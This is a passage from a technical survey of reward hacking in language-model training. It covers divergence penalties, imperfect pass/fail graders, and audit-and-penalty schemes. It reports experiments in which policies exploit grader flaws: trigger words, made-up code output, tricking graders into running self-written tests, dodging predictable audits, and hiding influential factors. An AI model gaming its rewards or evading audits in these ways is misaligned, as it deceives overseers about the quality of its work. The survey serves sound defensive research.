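They also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify because of an outlier. The researchers then searched for token strings that scored very high. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats from the reference and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so the construction would not have worked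 against this model with the strings they found. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small, early reward models and describe the scores, not the errors.

Light tails don't make a KL penalty safe if the errors depend on the true reward. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get scores with a noise standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The highest scores come almost entirely from the noisy group, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1. They suggest that a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

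### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself over the policy's responses, then subtracts 1. In the table's heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.002 nats as the threshold rises, while the chi-squared divergence grows from 10,000 to 10 million.

Chi-squared divergence is therefore a better match than KL divergence for the damage that scoring errors can do. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits a policy's average overestimate in terms of its chi-squared divergence. KL divergence gives no such bound, because a policy can have a tiny KL divergence and still have an arbitrarily large average error. The chi-squared bound holds only if the mean squared error is finite. If the probability of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the mean squared error would be infinite, and the same construction would get around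 a chi-squared penalty too.

If training maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now rises in a straight line with the score, not exponentially. If scores range from 0 to R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as probable, compared with e^(R/τ) under a KL penalty. When R is ten times the penalty weight, these limits are 11 and 22,000.

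The difference is large in the earlier example, where 1% of the reference policy's responses are good and 0.1% are overrated gibberish.

| Penalty | Good responses | Gibberish | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| KL, τ = 1 | 0.9% | 95% | −0.92 |
| KL, best setting (τ = 3.3) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Chi-squared, best setting (β = 0.04) | 75% | 25% | 2.00 |

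Finding the best settings required the true rewards, which developers don't have. A chi-squared penalty can also be too weak. At β = 0.01, gibberish makes up 73% of the output and the average true reward falls back to 0.09.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses chi-squared divergence to guarantee a gain in true reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount.

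To derive the bound, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. We can then write

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a quantity can average at most √χ² under a new policy, where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Averaging the equation over the new policy and rearranging gives

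true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.5. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the divergence must be at least 2.25. At that minimum, the guaranteed true gain is 0.75. It falls to zero at a divergence of 6.25, and at 9 the bound allows a loss of 0.375.

For agents that take many steps, the divergence must compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only their choices in each state isn't enough, for the same reason that quantilizing each step separately can fail. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

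Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments with flawed proxies. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
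|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse. In the insulin task, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, while in the tomato task, using chi-squared divergence made the bigger difference. The chatbot results for KL and chi-squared are too close to tell apart, given the variation between runs. All these figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, so they show what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning. Comparing visits also requires training a second network to estimate the probability ratios.

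### The worst reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They solve for this reward exactly. Writing g for the proxy gain, again in standard deviations, the resulting guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

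This bound is tighter because it splits the policy's movement into two parts. The part that raises the proxy score accounts for g² of the divergence and raises the true reward by r × g. Only the other part, which accounts for the remaining χ² − g², can lower the true reward. With r = 0.8 and g = 1.5, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
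|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

Both bounds cross zero at the same divergence, whatever the values of r and g, so the new one guarantees larger gains but never guarantees an improvement where the old one does not. Both guarantee an improvement only if g exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². The proxy gain must therefore exceed 60% of the largest gain possible at that divergence when r = 0.8, and about 92% when r = 0.4.

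Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case results are partly due to the design, since the new method optimizes for the worst case. Some of the older method's weakness came from undertraining the network that estimates probability ratios. Training that network longer greatly reduced visits to states that the reference policy never reaches, where neither guarantee applies.

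A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Designers can use its worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects. But this version lost much of its advantage when the test used features that were missing during training, while the general version's results barely changed.

Neither method has a principled way to choose r, since measuring the correlation requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. But r also defines the worst case, so a good result at r = 0.9 means little if the actual correlation is 0.3.

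### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the chi-squared penalty to DPO, in which a policy's implied reward is τ log(π/π_ref). Their method, χPO, changes this to

β × [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]

In χPO's implied reward, the first term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the second from a KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, and the reward can then no longer be written in terms of the policy's probabilities. If a response starts at its reference probability and training raises its implied reward by ten times the penalty weight, DPO makes it about 22,000 times as probable, while χPO makes it about 9 times as probable.

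With n comparisons of the reference policy's responses, χPO's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most

constant × √(C × log(S/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy plus 1, and S is the number of policies that training can choose from. As with pessimistic value iteration, only the policy we compare with needs good coverage. The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the best policy under the penalty is among the S candidates. The constant grows as e^(2R), which is already about 400 for rewards between 0 and 3. The best β also depends on C, and a default choice that doesn't use C replaces √C in the bound with C.

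Huang and colleagues also prove that combining DPO with an imitation loss, as RPO does, can't give this guarantee in general. No algorithm can give it if preferences can form cycles, so that no reward explains them.

They compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
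|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform about equally at the standard setting in the first row. χPO is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training, but its penalty is also stronger at the same weight, because it includes DPO's penalty and adds another. The experiment supports using χPO to protect against bad settings more strongly than it supports using χPO to get a better policy from good ones.

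### Best-of-N by rejection sampling

In best-of-N, the number of draws controls both how much computation the system uses and how strongly it selects for high scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues separate the two by sampling from the chi-squared policy without any training:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses.
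3. Draw new responses one at a time. Reject any that score below λ, and accept each of the others with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted response. If N draws produce none, return one more draw without checking its score.

In the gibberish example with β = 0.04 and R = 10, λ is zero. The system always accepts gibberish, accepts good responses 30% of the time and never accepts ordinary ones. Good responses are ten times as common as gibberish, so three quarters of the accepted responses are good. The system takes 250 draws on average to accept a response, and a larger N doesn't change the share of accepted responses that are good. Best-of-N does almost as well at N = 200, with an average true reward of 1.95 instead of 2.00, but its average drops to 0.47 at N = 1,000 and approaches −1 as N increases further.

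Let ε be the root mean squared error of the scores on the reference policy's responses. With the best β, the new method's regret relative to any policy with coverage C is at most a constant times √C × ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, however many responses it draws. Best-of-N's worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), even with the best N. If ε is 0.001, C and R are close to 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the new method. The new method needs about 1,000 draws to achieve this, while best-of-N needs about 100.

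On school-level math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. The method removes the risk that more computation will make the results steadily worse, but developers still have to choose β. The best value depends on C and ε, which they usually don't know, and a poor β gives a poor policy at every N.

### Cautious training followed by online training

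Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that stays closer to its reference in the first stage does more reward hacking in the second.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three penalty weights, then optimized each version against a proxy score, the average from three small reward models. The true reward was accuracy on school-level math problems. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeded the second over the run. The total was 31.1 at a penalty weight of 0.31, 43.0 at 1.0 and 145.8 at 2.38.

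This is weak evidence because the paper reports no repeat runs, and three unrelated numbers would fall in this order one time in six. The second-stage penalty also increased with the first-stage weight, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

The measure is also questionable. For most of training, the difference was negative, meaning the proxy score had grown less than accuracy relative to their starting values. At the lowest weight it reached −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero and the calculation divided by a tiny number. Totals on such different scales can't be compared between runs.

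Sahoo and colleagues propose that stronger penalties make a policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to make real improvements. But entropy, a measure of this variety, was almost the same for the three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. In the paper's derivation, entropy also rises with the penalty weight, which contradicts the proposition the derivation is meant to prove. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with the weight, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. A more informative experiment would use the same second-stage penalty for all three policies and repeat each run several times.

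## False accepts and false rejects in pass/fail graders

A pass/fail grader scores every response 1 or 0, so a wrong response that it accepts scores no higher than a correct one. Developers use such graders in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method is now a standard way to train language models to reason, and it usually uses the GRPO algorithm.

A false accept passes wrong work, and a false reject fails correct work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and find that the usual direction of error depends on what the grader checks:

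- Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference answer, and mostly err by rejecting. Some treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.
- Unit tests run a program on sample inputs, and mostly err by accepting. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed.
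- Model judges are language models that read the response, and they also tend to accept too much. On a set of math problems, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges pass a response that consists of a single colon.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Suppose a grader's errors are random, so that every wrong response has the same chance a of passing and every correct one has the same chance b of failing. If the policy is correct with probability c, the expected scores are

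- correct response: 1 − b
- wrong response: a
- average response: a + (1 − a − b) × c

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. If J = 1 − a − b, a correct response then has an expected advantage of J(1 − c) and a wrong one has −Jc. A perfect grader has J = 1, which gives advantages of 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. J is zero if correct and wrong work pass equally often, and negative if wrong work passes more often.

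GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, σ, which makes the gap between correct and wrong responses J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to work out how the share of wrong responses, w, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response,

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

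where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Halving J roughly doubles the training time but doesn't change where training ends up. If the policy never solves a problem, w is 1 and it learns nothing from that problem, however good the grader.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

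| J | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiments didn't test the other prediction, that noisy training eventually catches up. That prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

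J doesn't explain every result even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards for whole questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than 4 points of accuracy with 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30% (J = 0.4).

### Is it better to reject too much?

Developers often hear that they should prefer false rejects to false accepts. This advice fits the regret bound, in which overestimates matter more than underestimates. The two settings with J = 0.3 are also consistent with it, since accuracy was 1.4 points higher with only false rejects than with only false accepts.

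The formula J/σ may explain this. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a grader with 70% false rejects and no false accepts passes only 4% of responses, so the scores vary little and σ is small. A grader with 70% false accepts and no false rejects passes 74%, and σ is larger. In large groups, the learning signal is therefore 2.3 times as strong with the false rejects. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, it is only about 1.25 times as strong, because nearly three quarters of the groups contain no passing response and so give no learning signal. On a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the comparison reverses exactly. Random false rejects are therefore less harmful than random false accepts on hard problems, but not on easy ones.

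Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the two rates separately while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple Python problems. Their results do not clearly support the advice. The sweep includes ten pairs of settings with the rates swapped. Peak reward, measured with correct grading, was higher with more false rejects in six pairs, higher with more false accepts in three, and tied in one. For example, more false rejects gave the higher reward with rates of 50% and 5% (0.896 against 0.878), but more false accepts did with rates of 50% and 15% (0.886 against 0.860). Each setting had only one run, and even noise-free runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.010.

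The sweep also can't show whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm, because Plesner and colleagues applied each error to a whole group of responses at once. A false-reject event alone fails every response, and a false-accept event alone passes every response, so either one erases the comparison within the group. If both happen, all the verdicts flip. With rates of 50% and 5%, a group's signal survives 47.5% of the time, disappears 50% of the time and reverses 2.5% of the time, regardless of which error has the higher rate. A penalty for bad formatting complicates this slightly, but it doesn't make the two kinds of error distinguishable. Plesner and colleagues also say that the differences don't establish a general preference.

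### Errors that a policy can trigger

Systematic errors, which depend on what the response contains, are a better reason to avoid false accepts. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it passes any response containing a certain phrase. If 2% of wrong responses contain the phrase, the false-accept rate is 2% and J is 0.98. A response with the phrase always passes, while one without it passes only if it is correct, perhaps 20% of the time, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains it, the false-accept rate is 100%, J is zero and learning stops.

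*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors like this in a correct grader for decimal arithmetic and trained two models: a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a starting accuracy of 21%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that started at 16%.

| Grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
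| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning, although random false rejects lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points within the training budget. Systematic false accepts did much more damage. When the grader passed approximate answers, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

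The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy plateaued. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output, so accuracy collapsed. Egashira and colleagues looked at how common a phrase is initially and whether responses containing it are better or worse than average. Common phrases that accompany bad answers cause collapse, while rare ones tend to fade. In OLMo, "reason step by" and "let me verify" accompanied slightly worse answers to about the same degree, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and led to a final accuracy of 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and accuracy reached 89%.

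A stricter grader can produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that passed approximate answers and removed half of its error region, so that it passed wrong answers only on one side of the correct value. This grader made strictly fewer false accepts at the start, so a designer comparing initial error rates would have chosen it, yet the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors on only one side pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas the correct answer stays in the middle when errors on both sides are accepted.

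Systematic false rejects don't necessarily have the same result, even when they are extremely common. One grader failed every answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the detector by repeating words, and both then learned arithmetic. The policy must be able to find some way to pass, however, so it learns nothing about a topic if the grader fails every answer on it.

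When the "python" trigger caused a false accept only half the time, the policies did not exploit it, because correct answers passed more reliably. Using the correct grader on every tenth step reduced the plateaus to delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

In practice, graders' errors fall between these extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies natural gaps in unit tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these gaps inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the false accepts didn't spread over 800 steps. Model judges are easier to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge, true reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real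 tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, so a low false-reject rate did not protect the policy.

### Learning only from rejections

Some graders are reliable in only one direction. For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call such graders one-sided in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured several on the responses of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before training.

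| Grader | Task | Share of rejected responses that are wrong | Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Share of wrong responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests | LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| Public tests | TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Format and range checks | Logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Model judge | Olympiad problems | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

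Even when J is high, most of the programs a grader accepts can be wrong. The TACO tests have a false-accept rate of 12% and no false rejects, so J is 0.88. But only about 6% of the model's programs are correct, so nearly two thirds of the programs the tests accept are wrong.

Xu, He and colleagues propose negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), which never rewards a response for passing:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the grader passes or fails each one.
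2. Training lowers the probability of each failing response. This push weakens as the response becomes less likely than under the reference policy.
3. The algorithm multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed.

The last step is included because lowering one response's probability raises the probability of others, which may be just as bad. The algorithm ignores a group if all 16 responses fail, since the group contains no evidence of a better alternative. If some pass, probability can shift from the failed responses to ones that are probably better.

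Across the five tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. The comparison depends on the number of attempts, as the results on CodeContests show.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
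|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO preserves a wider range of solutions, but GRPO is much better if the model gets only one attempt. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is correct, and these tasks lack a grader that can do so. NOPO also does not suppress false accepts. On CodeContests, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell only from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO, though it rose with GRPO.

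The main results were measured on the training problems, although training never used the true grades. On other programming benchmarks, the model trained on CodeContests averaged 23.7% before training, 23.3% after GRPO and 29.5% after NOPO. On the Olympiad problems, where the judge caught few errors, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with one model and 0.5 points lower with the other. Long runs can become unstable, so Xu, He and colleagues kept the last checkpoint saved before the policy's responses became too random.

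### What stricter grading costs

Designers can reduce false accepts by requiring a response to pass several checks. Suppose each check passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 5% of correct ones, the checks' errors are independent, and 10% of responses are correct.

| Checks required | False accepts | False rejects | J | Share of accepted responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.75 | 65% |
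| 2 | 4% | 9.8% | 0.86 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.85 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% | 0.77 | 0.4% |

J peaks at two checks, but the accepted work keeps getting more reliable as checks are added, so the right number depends on the use. If a system draws responses until one passes and delivers that one, a single check gives a correct answer only 35% of the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites earlier work showing that extra sampling cannot raise this kind of limit. Three checks raise the figure to 92%, and the false rejects only add computation, increasing the draws per answer from 4 to about 11.

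As with ensembles, adding checks doesn't remove the errors they share. If 2% of wrong responses fool every check, the false-accept rate can't fall below 2%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding a unit test or a proof to a judge should therefore help more than adding another judge.

*JURY-RL* (2026) measures the trade-off. It rewards the policy's most common answer only if the system can prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of the answers this check accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model judge. However, it accepted only 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. For every 100 correct answers, the proof check rejected about 8 more of them than the judge did and accepted about 14 fewer wrong ones. Wrong answers still got through because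 Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

Another option is to abstain when checks disagree. If training ignores any response on which two of the checks in the example disagree, only 0.25% of correct responses count as failures, instead of 9.8%. But the policy then learns nothing from another 9.5% of correct responses, and 32% of wrong ones go unpenalized. Training may therefore shift the policy towards wrong answers on which the checks disagree. A less drastic option is to use the disagreement, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does by making the spread among several judges part of the training signal.

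If designers can make only a few trusted checks, such as expert reviews, they should use them on whichever verdict is less reliable. For TACO's public tests, that means rechecking the programs that passed, because about two in three were wrong, while no correct program failed. For rule-based math checkers, it means rechecking rejections, because at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a system in which a small model rechecks only the answers a checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and the time per training step by 6%, but the developers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

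Designers can also look for false accepts before training the policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) runs a grader alongside a stricter one and collects responses that only the first accepts. But the policy's responses change during training, so an earlier check can miss the errors that matter later. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fine-tuned model judges on phrases known to fool them. The fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges, but a new search found phrases that made the fine-tuned judges pass 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

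## Audits, penalties and mechanisms with bounded loss

Training reinforces a phrase that fools a grader for as long as using it increases the reward. Designers who can't remove the grader's error may still be able to remove the incentive to exploit it, for example by checking some of the accepted work more carefully and penalizing the cheating they find. Economists call this kind of problem mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that participants who pursue their own interests gain nothing by exploiting those rules.

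### How often to audit

Suppose undetected cheating earns g more than honest work, and detected cheating earns F less than honest work. If auditors detect a share p of all cheating, its expected advantage over honest work is

(1 − p) × g − p × F

Cheating therefore fails to pay when

p ≥ g / (g + F)

With g = 1 and F = 9, auditors need to detect 10% of the cheating. If audits catch only half of the cheating in the work they cover, auditors have to audit 20% of the work. Raising F to 99 would cut the required detection rate to 1%, which makes large fines look like an easy substitute for audits.

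However, the scale of the rewards limits F. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, undetected cheating always gets 1, and detected cheating gets 0. Compared with working honestly, a policy that can solve 20% of the problems gains 0.8 on average if its cheating goes undetected and loses 0.2 if it is caught, so auditors must detect at least 80% of the cheating to remove the incentive. For a policy that can solve 90%, detecting 10% is enough. Pass/fail rewards without negative values therefore require the most auditing on the problems where the policy is weakest.

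The required detection rate also depends on the gain from each false claim. With F = 9, a false claim worth 1 requires a 10% detection rate, and one worth 3 requires 25%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies the general problem, in which a designer chooses a separate audit probability for each kind of report.

### Audits in language-model training

Studying the grader's records more closely can't replace audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, compare two cases with the same grader, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training produces identical records in both cases, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart.

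Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They then added a correction that makes the wrong answers found by audits less likely, without slowing the growth of the acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The correction changes the policy's update directly, so the reward scale doesn't limit its strength. Their theory assumes that the grader never rejects correct work.

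In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty into the reward instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader that could be tricked into running tests the model had written. A program that passed got a reward of 3.5, and one that compiled but failed got 0.5. If an audit showed that an accepted program failed the real tests, its reward became −2.5. Relative to an ordinary failure, the gain g from an undetected hack and the penalty F for a detected one are both 3. Random audits would therefore have to detect half of the hacks to remove the incentive, but the budget covered only a third of the accepted programs.

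| Which accepted programs were audited | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single programs at random | 46–56% |
| All those in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| All those in the groups with the fewest accepted programs | Near 0% |

About a quarter of the programs were hacks at the start, so hacking grew under both kinds of random audit, as the inequality predicts. The last method worked with about half as many audits because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of 16, an accepted program has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one accepted and 0.56 if it is one of 12. Auditing a program that is the only one accepted therefore removes a much larger incentive. The method still needs a minimum budget, as it succeeded when Li and colleagues audited 20% of accepted programs and failed at 10%.

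Larger penalties did not make up for too few audits. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so no advantage in a group of 16 can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. If a group's accepted programs are all hacks and its other programs all get the same reward, auditing the whole group reverses the sign of the hacks' advantages but does not change their size, whatever the penalty. Random audits would then have to cover half of such groups to cancel the advantage of hacking. In two runs, Li and colleagues lowered the reward for a detected hack to −11.5 and audited 40% of accepted programs, selecting whole groups at a time. Hacking persisted in both runs, although the inequality requires auditing only 20% at that penalty.

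Without this division, large fines cause a different problem. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot against a reward model of the same size. An audit replaced this reward model's proxy score with a "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models' scores, and fined any overestimate beyond a tolerance. They kept the audit rate times the fine equal to 1, because Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime predicts that equal expected fines deter equally. Language-model judges then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

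| Audit rate | Fine per unit of overestimate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, partly because the incentives were not quite equal. An audit also removes the undeserved score, so each additional unit of overestimate beyond the tolerance lowers the expected reward by 0.2 with 20% audits but by only 0.02 with 2% audits, which is barely enough to discourage cheating.

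The other reason is that rare fines give a sparse and erratic signal. Each training step used 512 responses. If 1% of them deserved a fine, 2% audits would find about one every ten steps, and the steps in between would reward the behaviour as usual. When a large fine arrived, it dominated the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, compared with −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none.

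Wang, Du and colleagues also tried auditing responses that their reward model scored far higher than a second reward model did. This gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but it used more audits than planned and was no more efficient per audit than random checks. Targeting may have mattered more in Li and colleagues' experiment because random audits left hacking profitable there, whereas Wang, Du and colleagues' fines already made overestimates unprofitable under random audits.

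A policy can also avoid audits if the audit rule is predictable. The number of responses just below the audit threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, though the difference from random audits was not statistically significant. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a stronger effect when a model must report which factors influenced its answer. If auditors check factors in proportion to their reported influence, a simulated agent that maximizes its score reports 36.9% of the factors as having no influence. The agent reports everything truthfully when the choice of audits doesn't depend on its report. Making 10% of the auditing independent of the report restores about 98% of truthful reporting. Language models given explicit reward tables also switched from hiding factors to reporting them.

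### When the auditor is learned too

If a trained model decides when to audit, its rewards matter as well. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a solver that may cheat and an auditor that gains reward for each catch but loses some for each audit and false alarm. Suppose a catch earns 1, an audit subtracts 0.1 and false alarms carry no extra penalty. The auditor breaks even when 10% of the solver's work is bad. If less is bad, auditing reduces the auditor's expected reward, so audits become rarer and the solver again gains by cheating.

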